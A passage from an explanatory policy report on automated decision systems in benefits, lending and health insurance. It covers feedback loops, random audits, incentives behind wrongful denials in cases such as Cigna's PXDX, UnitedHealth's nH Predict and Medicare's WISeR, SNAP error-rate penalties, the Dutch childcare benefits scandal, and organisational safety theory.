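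DWP also compared groups of claimants. The model flagged people in some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, but staff confirmed fraud in a smaller share of their flagged cases. This suggests too many checks on those groups, which DWP could see only because it calculated the share of checks that found fraud. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff rejected a similar share of the flagged requests from each group. DWP also treats this as a reason to retrain the model, but it is weaker evidence of a fault because the same pattern could arise if fraudulent requests were more common among non-UK nationals.

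These comparisons cover only flagged requests, so they can't show how much fraud the model misses in each group. The random sample could show this if it is large enough. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the details of the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether DWP uses outcomes from the random sample to train the next version.

In the Netherlands, an algorithm used in checking student grants gave more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) found the highest bias in a cluster of students who were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents. The British and Dutch figures both show unequal flagging, but observing a feedback loop build up would require comparing successive versions of a model and the checks each one produced. The evidence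 for runaway loops therefore still comes mainly from mathematics and simulation.

### What the repairs cost

One repair requires no extra checks because it changes only the records. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding a share of each district's finds equal to its share of police visits. The benefits office would discard 60% of its 30 finds in group A and 40% of its 20 finds in group B, leaving 12 in each, and the next year's checks would split evenly. This removes more than half of the finds from the training data, which makes the estimates noisier. It can't help a group that gets no checks, and it assumes that investigators look equally hard in both groups.

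Random checks keep providing information about the whole population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the IRS, the US tax authority, uses a stratified random sample to estimate what is happening among all taxpayers. Suppose the benefits office's targeted checks find 15 frauds per 100 and random ones find 5, the same ratio as DWP's. Moving 100 of its 1,000 yearly checks to random selection would reduce the number of frauds it finds from 150 to 140. The loss would probably be smaller, because the office would give up its least promising targeted checks first. Half of the 100 random checks would fall in group B, so the office would need about four years to estimate that group's fraud rate to within three percentage points.

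To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a lender has to approve a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse. A random check of its refusals isn't enough, because there are no repayments to examine. Suppose the lender makes 200 such loans, earns £50 on each one that is repaid and loses £500 on each default. If 30% default, the lender loses £23,000 and learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about six percentage points. If fewer than 9% default, it learns that its refusals were losing it money.

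Lenders can reduce the cost by making the loans small or by choosing people just below the approval line. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) develops the second approach. It shows that a lender that never explores can settle on too high a threshold and approve too few people from minority groups. But with this approach, the lender still doesn't learn whether applicants far below the line would repay. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the overall score by about half a percent, though the simulation did not measure the full effect on cash.

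Refusals are easier to follow up where outcomes are public. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes doing so in automated cryptocurrency trading, where software can track the price of an asset it declined to buy. A lender could at most check how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, which may have had different terms. Estimating their repayment from approved borrowers is easier still, but the same paper cites research from 2004 that found the necessary assumption held only under narrow conditions. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assign each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train the model to perform well in the worst case within those ranges. In their simulated lending market, this worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome, but someone has to supply a believable range.

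Corrective feedback also depends on overturned decisions reaching the people responsible for the rule, which didn't happen with the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt. For staff, the main extra work is recording why each decision changed. Organisations should be careful about simply adding overturned cases to the training data, because those cases come only from people who appealed. The software's decisions could become more generous to the kinds of claimants who appeal and stay just as harsh to everyone else.

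Any fix is less useful when outcomes arrive late. A bank that makes three-year loans and replaces its model every year won't know a model's final results until at least two years after retiring it. It could use missed first payments as an early signal, but some borrowers who miss one will recover, and others will default later despite paying on time at first. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a feedback loop's effects may become visible only after an organisation has used a model for some time, so a short pilot can miss them.

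### Is it fair to leave decisions to chance?

Chien and colleagues note that random approval may be unethical in lending, hiring and medicine. Someone who gets a loan by chance may be unable to repay it and end up with a worse credit record, and a patient may undergo an unnecessary test. Random checks also put people under investigation when nothing suggests they have done anything wrong.

The usual alternative is also risky. A lender that always refuses one group is acting on an untested guess, and the group's members go without loans while nobody learns whether the guess was right. A random check also gives every claimant the same chance of selection, which may be fairer than repeatedly selecting people because investigators once checked their neighbours more closely.

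Random approval also gives people something they asked for. In a trial in Nigeria in 2019 and 2020, a digital lender approved half of the 46,937 participants regardless of their credit scores, with first loans of up to about $36. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports the trial and the benefit named in its title. But an average gain doesn't help a borrower who gets into financial trouble, and the lender and later applicants benefit most from what the lender learns. A lender could partly address this objection by absorbing the losses and keeping failed trial loans off people's credit records.

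Chien and colleagues also consider telling refused applicants what they could change to win approval, which leaves the choice to them. This works well when the change, such as paying off another debt, makes repayment more likely. Otherwise, people learn to satisfy the model without becoming safer borrowers. The approach also doesn't help applicants refused only because of a characteristic they can't change.

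None of these arguments justifies refusing people at random, least of all when the law entitles them to the money. A benefits office rarely needs random approvals either, since an investigator can usually establish whether a claimant qualifies. Random checks are much easier to defend if payments continue during the check. In its 2025 enquiries, HMRC stopped Child Benefit before asking any questions, which would be hard to justify for a parent selected at random.

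## What reviewers, managers and firms are rewarded for

Case review and system design both depend on whether the people and firms responsible gain or lose by doing them well. For example, random checks find less fraud than targeted ones, so investigators whose managers judge them by how much fraud they find have a reason to avoid random checks, even when the office needs the information these checks provide.

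### Paying for speed

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. A manager can easily count the cases a reviewer clears but can't easily see how carefully she reads them. If the manager pays her for speed, she will work faster and, because her attention is limited, read less carefully.

When the employer can measure speed exactly but can't measure care at all, the best bonus for an extra unit of speed is:

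value of the extra speed − k × value of a unit of care

Here k is the amount of care lost for each unit of speed gained. Suppose clearing one more case a day is worth £5 to the benefits office, but rushing lets through errors that cost £6. The best bonus is then below zero, so the office should pay a fixed salary and not reward speed. If measured speed also depends partly on luck and workers dislike risk, the best bonus is closer to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output. The result depends on people taking some care without being paid for it, which is plausible for most reviewers but not all.

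A quota works much like a bonus for speed. Suppose a reviewer must clear 100 cases in an eight-hour day. A proper check takes 10 minutes, approving a decision without one takes a minute, and writing the required justification for an override takes another 20 minutes. If 4% of the decisions are wrong, she has time to check about 39 of the 100. Unless she can tell at a glance which cases need checking, she can expect to catch at most about 39% of the wrong decisions, however skilled she is.

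Having to justify each override in writing also tempts a reviewer to approve doubtful cases. She could approve 20 more decisions in the time it takes to write one justification. If her manager reads the justifications but never looks at her approvals, she may get into trouble for a wrong override but probably not for a wrong approval. The Dutch caseworkers who used Avola faced similar pressure.

Managers have good reasons for requiring written justifications and for setting a quota. At the benefits office, review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right, and having to write a justification may discourage careless ones. Without the quota, a reviewer who checked everything properly would clear only about 44 cases a day, and claimants would wait longer. The office could instead try to measure care by planting known errors in the queue and re-examining a random sample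 of both approvals and overrides. But whoever re-examines the cases also needs a reason to find mistakes. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals lacked one, because the errors they found lowered the Board's own accuracy figure.

### When a wrongful denial pays

Firms can also gain from mistakes. Suppose an insurer saves a sum S by wrongly refusing to pay for a treatment, and the patient appeals and wins with probability q. The insurer must then pay S after all, plus a penalty P. Its expected gain from the denial is:

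(1 − q)S − qP

The denial therefore pays unless:

P > S(1 − q)/q

At the benefits office, 8% of wrongful refusals ended in a successful appeal. With q at 8%, the penalty would have to exceed 11.5 times S, or $11,500 for a $1,000 treatment. An insurer that loses an appeal and pays only the original claim pays no penalty.

The formula assumes that the insurer keeps everything it saves, cares only about the average financial result and spends nothing on handling denials or appeals. It also assumes that mistakes have no other cost, but an insurer may lose customers or attract a regulator's attention, and an untreated patient may need more expensive care later. A manager who keeps the rules that save money and fixes the ones that lose it could cause many wrongful denials without intending any, so the formula does not imply that insurers deliberately refuse valid claims.

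Handling costs matter most for small claims. If processing a denial costs c, denying a claim saves the insurer money only when (1 − q)S is greater than qP + c. When c is high, paying a small claim is often cheaper than questioning it.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna had found a way to make c very small. Processing a denial normally involved a nurse and then a company doctor, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheaper claims without review. More than a decade before the report, it introduced a system called PXDX, in which software compares each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

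According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, which is about two months' work for 180 full-time doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

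One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, who needed a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. When he appealed, Cigna upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it was justified.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, refusing a $350 claim would save the insurer about $332 on average before handling costs. A conventional review could cost most of that, while 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs a few cents. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna added the test after acknowledging in a presentation that doing so would create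 "a negative customer experience".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the work on PXDX, said the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse.

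The records don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If the software's list is good, most may have been right, and a doctor could have added little by reading each file. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds can't have done that. Lawsuits by former patients will test this point. In one, members of Cigna plans asked a federal court in California in October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

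### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Another lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million other patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Such a target gives staff who think a patient needs another week a strong reason to follow the program's estimate instead.

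The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth had stopped paying for Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care. UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

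The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions and how much it expected to save on this care by buying naviHealth. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, but not the program's source code. These documents could show whether incentives gave the predictions more influence than the company admits.

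The case is far from a verdict. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the request came more than a year late. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota nevertheless allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet certified a class, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

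The complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials but won about 90% of those appeals. The second figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not the program's error rate, though people often quote it that way. The appeal rate was much higher for a related decision, admission to skilled nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined admission requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%.

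These differences greatly change the penalty needed to make a denial unprofitable:

| Denials | Appealed and reversed | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint against UnitedHealth (alleged) | 0.18% | 555 × S |
| Cigna's PXDX, if every appeal succeeded | 5% | 19 × S |
| The benefits office | 8% | 11.5 × S |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 9.3% | 9.8 × S |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 17% | 4.8 × S |

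Except for the benefits office, the percentages are shares of all denials. Patients probably win more often when a denial is wrong, so the real multiples should be lower, though still large. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, according to KFF, so a penalty of 4.8 times S would be about $78,000.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. In six states, technology companies now use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain. If a doctor doesn't request approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

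Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a company refuses a request, CMS pays it a share of what Medicare would typically have spent, unless a provider gets the refusal overturned by resubmitting the request or appealing. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a law firm's note, cites an allegation that the share is up to 20%, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25%. The latter also reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

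Suppose Medicare usually pays $1,000 for a procedure and the company's share is 20%. The company gets $200 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. If it wrongly refuses a request and faces an 8% chance of reversal, its expected payment is $184. If the refusal is reversed, CMS takes back only the $200, which the company wouldn't have earned by approving the request, so P in the earlier formula is zero.

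CMS relies on safeguards to make up for this. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays to process each submission but can be paid only once per patient for each service. CMS audits decisions and pays the company less if they are inaccurate or late. It can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

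The reductions may be too small to deter wrongful refusals. A low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS (EFF, 2026). If a company earned $200 for each refusal that wasn't overturned, 1,000 correct refusals would earn it $200,000. Another 200 wrongful refusals, of which providers overturned 8%, would add $36,800. After a 10% cut to the total, the company would still have about $213,000, or $13,000 more than if it had made only the correct refusals and taken no cut. A 10% cut doesn't deter a company whose wrongful refusals add more than about 11% to its income. Expulsion would be a stronger threat, because the company would lose all its future payments.

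HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% relative to their earlier levels. Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

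Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards unnecessary treatment. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that spending on skin substitutes, one of the services covered, had risen nearly 700% in two years. Paying someone else to refuse treatment may not correct this, because the two incentives together could lead to a sensible total amount of treatment but with the wrong patients receiving it.

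Delays have also harmed people who should have been approved. EFF reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days, and that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. However, not every failure followed the financial incentive. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

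CMS has begun to exempt providers with good records. To qualify, a provider must have submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved (National Law Review, *Willy Wonka and WISeR*, 2026). This saves careful doctors work, but the reviewing company helps determine who qualifies, and it can't earn money by refusing requests from exempt providers. CMS should therefore check refusals especially closely for providers just below 90%.

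### What a doctor's signature achieves

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025 and applies to state-regulated health insurers. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must also take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

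Requiring a qualified person to decide is the weaker part. Cigna's doctors signed PXDX denials, and WISeR already requires clinical review of every refusal. A signature doesn't change what the insurer saves, how often patients appeal or what a lost appeal costs. If a doctor earning $200 an hour spent 10 minutes on van Terheyden's $350 claim, the review would add about $33 to the cost of a denial, and the denial would still be profitable. The review helps only if the doctor is willing to approve the claim, and a scorecard that counts completed cases discourages her from spending time on reading that might change her mind.

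Still, a signature makes a named professional responsible, and she may risk her licence if she signs without looking. It also gives patients something specific to enforce, as UnitedHealth's statement that physicians would decide allowed the Lokken case to continue. The rule about individual circumstances goes further, because a regulator can ask what in the patient's file supported the denial. Regulators would need to inspect review times, doctors' targets and a random sample of denials to make the rule effective.

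Sampling would also let a regulator avoid the penalty formula. If the regulator estimated the number of wrongful denials from a random sample and charged the insurer for all of them, a charge slightly above S for each would be enough, because the penalty would no longer have to make up for denials that are never appealed.

### Error rates in food assistance

The United States uses a version of this approach in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helped about 42 million people a month buy food in 2024. States use caseworkers and software to decide who qualifies, and the federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of the benefits. A state that took less care therefore saved on administration, while the federal government paid for most of the resulting overpayments.

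Each month, state reviewers draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP, investigate their circumstances and recalculate what they should have received. Federal reviewers recheck part of the sample, and the Department of Agriculture adjusts each state's payment error rate for any disagreements. The rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so they can't cancel out, and excludes small errors. In the 2024 fiscal year the national rate was 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. The rate includes honest mistakes by households and officials, and most of it is not fraud.

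A law Congress passed in July 2025 ties states' costs to this rate. From October 2027, a state with an error rate below 6% will pay nothing towards benefits. Other states will pay 5% of the cost for a rate from 6% to below 8%, 10% for a rate from 8% to below 10%, and 15% for a rate of 10% or more. Before the law, only states with rates well above the national average for two years in a row faced penalties.

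Unlike a penalty for lost appeals, this charge doesn't depend on anyone complaining, and a state can reduce it by fixing whatever causes the most errors. But the steps are steep. A state that issues $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $300 million with an error rate of 10.0% and $200 million with a rate of 9.9%. If the rate behaved like a simple proportion, a sample of 1,000 households would measure a true rate of 10% only to within about two percentage points, so luck could decide which bill the state gets. (States with extremely high rates can also delay the charge by a year or two, which briefly rewards some of them for doing worse.)

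States can also lower their error rate without making better decisions. Suppose 100 households receive equal benefits. Twenty have irregular wages and an error rate of 30%, while the other 80 have a rate of 5%, so the overall rate is 10%. If the state demands so many payslips that half of the households with irregular wages give up, the overall rate falls to 7.8%, although no remaining household gets a more accurate payment. The state's share of the cost drops from 15% to 5%, and it pays that share for fewer households.

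Some evidence supports this concern. The economists Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde found in 2003 that when states made households prove their eligibility more often, error rates fell, but so did participation. More frequent checks can also remove people who no longer qualify, so not all of the drop in participation was harmful. States could reduce errors with less burden by using reliable wage data or simplifying the rules, but those changes may take longer than asking for another document.

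Some states have tampered with the measurement instead. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that states had used consultants and review committees to remove errors from their samples. The department didn't publish national error rates for 2015 or 2016 because the data were unreliable, and several states, including Virginia and Wisconsin, later paid settlements. Under the 2025 law, states have much more money to gain from disputing a sampled case. Federal re-checks limit this if the federal reviewers see the original evidence and not just a file the state has tidied up.

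The payment error rate covers only households that receive SNAP, so wrongly refusing someone doesn't raise it. States review a separate sample of refusals and terminations, but the law doesn't base cost-sharing on the results. If Congress also charged states for wrongful refusals, they would have less reason to turn eligible people away, though neither sample would include families who were put off applying.

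## Who can see a failure and stop the system

People who want to fix a faulty decision system may not know it is failing or have the power to stop it. An organisation therefore has to decide who receives information about errors and what they can do with it.

### Five jobs

One faulty rule at the benefits office causes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. To find and repair it, the office needs people to do at least five jobs:

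| Job | Information they need | What they can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the rule | Errors that colleagues have traced to the rule | Rewrite or withdraw it | The owner needs another department's consent |
| Unit that compares errors across cases | Samples, overrides, appeals and complaints, sorted by cause | Find shared causes and tell the owner | Staff count errors but don't record causes |
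| Channel for bad news | Warnings from staff, claimants and lawyers | Get a warning past a manager who would rather not hear it | Each level of management softens the message |
| Independent reviewers | The original evidence as well as the file | Overturn decisions and contradict the office's own figures | They report to someone who gains from the decisions |
| Person with authority to stop the software | Any of these signals, and a threshold agreed in advance | Halt one kind of decision immediately | They must ask permission, or their career suffers if they stop it |

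A small office could combine some of these jobs, but it can't leave any out. Of the 160 successful appeals in the earlier example, 80 concern the faulty rule. If the appeals team files them by claimant, nobody will notice the pattern. If the team notices the pattern but nobody owns the rule, the team will have no one to report it to.

If the office's error rate doubles, every month that a warning waits for a meeting adds about 330 wrong decisions. Stopping the software can also do harm. Halting suspensions means the office overpays some people, while halting awards leaves new claimants without money unless staff take over. Deciding every case by hand would keep about ten people busy full-time. Whoever has the authority to stop the system therefore needs a plan for what replaces it, or they will hesitate to stop it.

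### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the policy, while the tax office, under the Ministry of Finance, pays the allowance and reclaims overpayments. The tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Most of the account below comes from *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

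The most damaging rule came from officials, not software. If a parent couldn't show that she had paid her required share of the childcare bill, or had left out a signature, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and couldn't account for 10% of her contribution would have to repay all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost her €1,000.

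The law did not explicitly require this "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the tax office consulted the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, who advised it to assess each case and reduce the allowance accordingly. He also called the strict reading arguable. The tax office chose the strict reading without asking ministers and then defended it in court.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the approach until October 2019. Professor Marseille told the inquiry that the tax office could have chosen a milder rule and that the courts would have accepted it, but Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the inquiry, thought they left the tax office almost no freedom to do so.

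The tax office increased its checks after a gang's use of false addresses to claim other benefits caused a political outcry in 2013. To select suspicious applications from parents for staff to examine, it used a risk model that learned from past correct and incorrect ones. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, caseworkers could not see what had produced a parent's score, so they had no way to question it.

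Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A special team investigated agencies it suspected of organising fraud. The tax office then stopped payments to all of an agency's clients, sometimes without warning, before examining any parent individually. Senior officials assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but had no figures to support this. In 2015 they noted that they should raise the "dilemma" of the 20% with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no record of the outcome.

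Parents in debt to the tax office could normally ask for a repayment plan they could afford. If officials labelled a parent as having acted with malice or gross negligence, she had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. If that sample was representative, at least 23,500 people wrongly lost the chance of an affordable plan.

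In late 2014 officials warned Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax office, that full repayment could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at Social Affairs did not favour the change, and Wiebes gave it no further thought. In March 2017 the technical coordinator of the tax office's benefits department told its managers that they had treated the parents in the CAF 11 case unlawfully and should compensate them. The managers didn't follow the advice, and nobody told Wiebes about it.

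That August the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the treatment of the CAF 11 families. Less than a month later Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he has since called idiotic. Wiebes and his predecessor, Frans Weekers, complained to the inquiry of a "layer of loam" that kept information from reaching ministers. Their complaint explains only part of the failure, because ministers did receive some warnings and didn't ask how many parents were affected.

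The inquiry identified a series of moments when someone could have prevented or reduced the harm:

| Who | What they could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and parliament | Let officials depart from the rules in cases of hardship | Left this out of the 2005 law |
| Tax office managers | Reclaim part of the allowance and check each parent before stopping payments | Reclaimed all of it and stopped payments to whole groups |
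| Ministers at Finance and Social Affairs | Change the law after the warnings of 2012 to 2016 | Made no concrete proposal |
| Benefits managers | Compensate the CAF 11 parents in March 2017 | Ignored the coordinator's advice |
| Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes | Compensate parents once he knew in June 2019 that officials had wronged them | Waited for an advisory committee |

Snel also let forced debt collection continue in similar cases until November 2019, when parliament insisted that he stop it.

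### What better case review could have caught

Many of the malice and gross negligence labels had defects visible in a single file. Officials had recorded no proper reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent why. A second assessor with enough time could have caught these errors, but many cases had no second assessor. Someone who opened each file before stopping payments might also have noticed that nothing in it implicated that particular parent.

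The tax office had a procedure for objections, but it was slow, and the people who ran it weren't independent of those who had made the original decision. Parents would have needed independent reviewers even if every rule had been fair.

But reviewing individual files more carefully would not have removed the all-or-nothing rule. A diligent reviewer would have found that the parent had underpaid, looked up the Council of State's rulings and confirmed the debt. A caseworker also could not have found the discrimination in the risk model by checking the applications it selected. She might have found a real mistake in every one without learning that applications with similar mistakes by Dutch citizens were less likely to be selected. Only someone who examined the model, or compared the selected applications with the rest, could have found the discrimination.

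No parent's file would have revealed the tax office's financial incentive either. The government gave the office an extra €25 million for checks and expected it to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

Court appeals blur the distinction between case review and system design, because a ruling on one person's case can change the rule for everyone. Appeals can expose an error shared by many cases, but they can also entrench it. In the Robodebt cases, tribunals rejected a bad rule, but the government department kept using it. The Dutch Council of State approved a bad rule for years, and each ruling made the rule harder to change, until the court changed it in 2019.

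Compensating the victims may have produced new errors. The government offered them a fixed sum, which Amnesty International criticised for ignoring individual circumstances. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents, that the Ministry of Finance had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. Paying quickly may still have been right after such a long delay, but treating parents as a group gave some too little and others too much.

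### Can organisation make complex systems safe?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next with little time to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

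His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they turned off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

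Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few accidents, are more hopeful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises their explanations for how these organisations do it. These organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance as well as innovation, and have people with overlapping duties check each other's work. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides. After a failure, they try to improve the system before they look for someone to blame.

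The two sides disagree about whether adding a control makes a system safer, since each control also adds complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA. She argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. She considers removing the hazard better still, because that reduces both risk and complexity.

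The Dutch case partly supports Perrow's followers, because the tax office's extra checks were a control meant to prevent fraud, and they ruined innocent families. But it wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because officials could foresee the harm to parents and had years to respond. Most benefit decisions are similar, since staff can often restore a payment before the rent is due. Perrow's pessimism applies better to automated trading, where Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

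Neither theory is easy to test, because Perrow started from accidents and his opponents started from organisations with good safety records. A benefits office that copies a nuclear plant's practices may not get the same results.

### Warnings that change nothing

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters rarely come as a complete surprise, because somebody usually knew about the danger and the organisation didn't act. From past disasters they draw six "unlearned lessons" for AI:

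- Organisations underestimate risks, often because each team knows only part of the problem.
- Incentives reward growth and speed over caution.
- Constant haste uses up safety margins.
- Staff learn to keep bad news to themselves.
- Parts that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.
- Designers and managers pass difficult decisions, and the blame for them, down to operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank shows that detecting a problem is not enough to get it fixed. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank left its bond holdings as they were. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

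Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in weather colder than the rockets were designed for increased the risk of failure. They had a channel for their warning and used it, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warning from stopping the launch.

According to Kroll and colleagues, a "safety culture" grows out of how an organisation actually treats people who speak up, and "is not an operating system" that managers can install. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, because in experiments an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent wasn't sincere. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions.

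Having leaders commit in advance to stopping seems more promising. Google and other technology companies do this through error budgets. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once faults have used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Leaders can usually override the delay, but they have to justify it afterwards, a requirement meant to discourage overrides.

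The benefits office could adopt a similar rule. If a monthly sample reached 28 errors, which is already a signal on the office's control chart, new suspensions would stop automatically until someone found the cause. A manager who wanted to restart them earlier would have to sign a written explanation. False alarms would be rare, and nobody would have to win an argument with a senior manager during a crisis.

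Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that error budgets work partly because reliability is in a technology company's long-term interest. An organisation that saves money through wrongful refusals has less reason to set a strict threshold or respect it, and may need outside pressure. They also draw their lessons from past disasters, but many rushed organisations that discourage bad news never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues don't measure how much any of their remedies reduces the risk.

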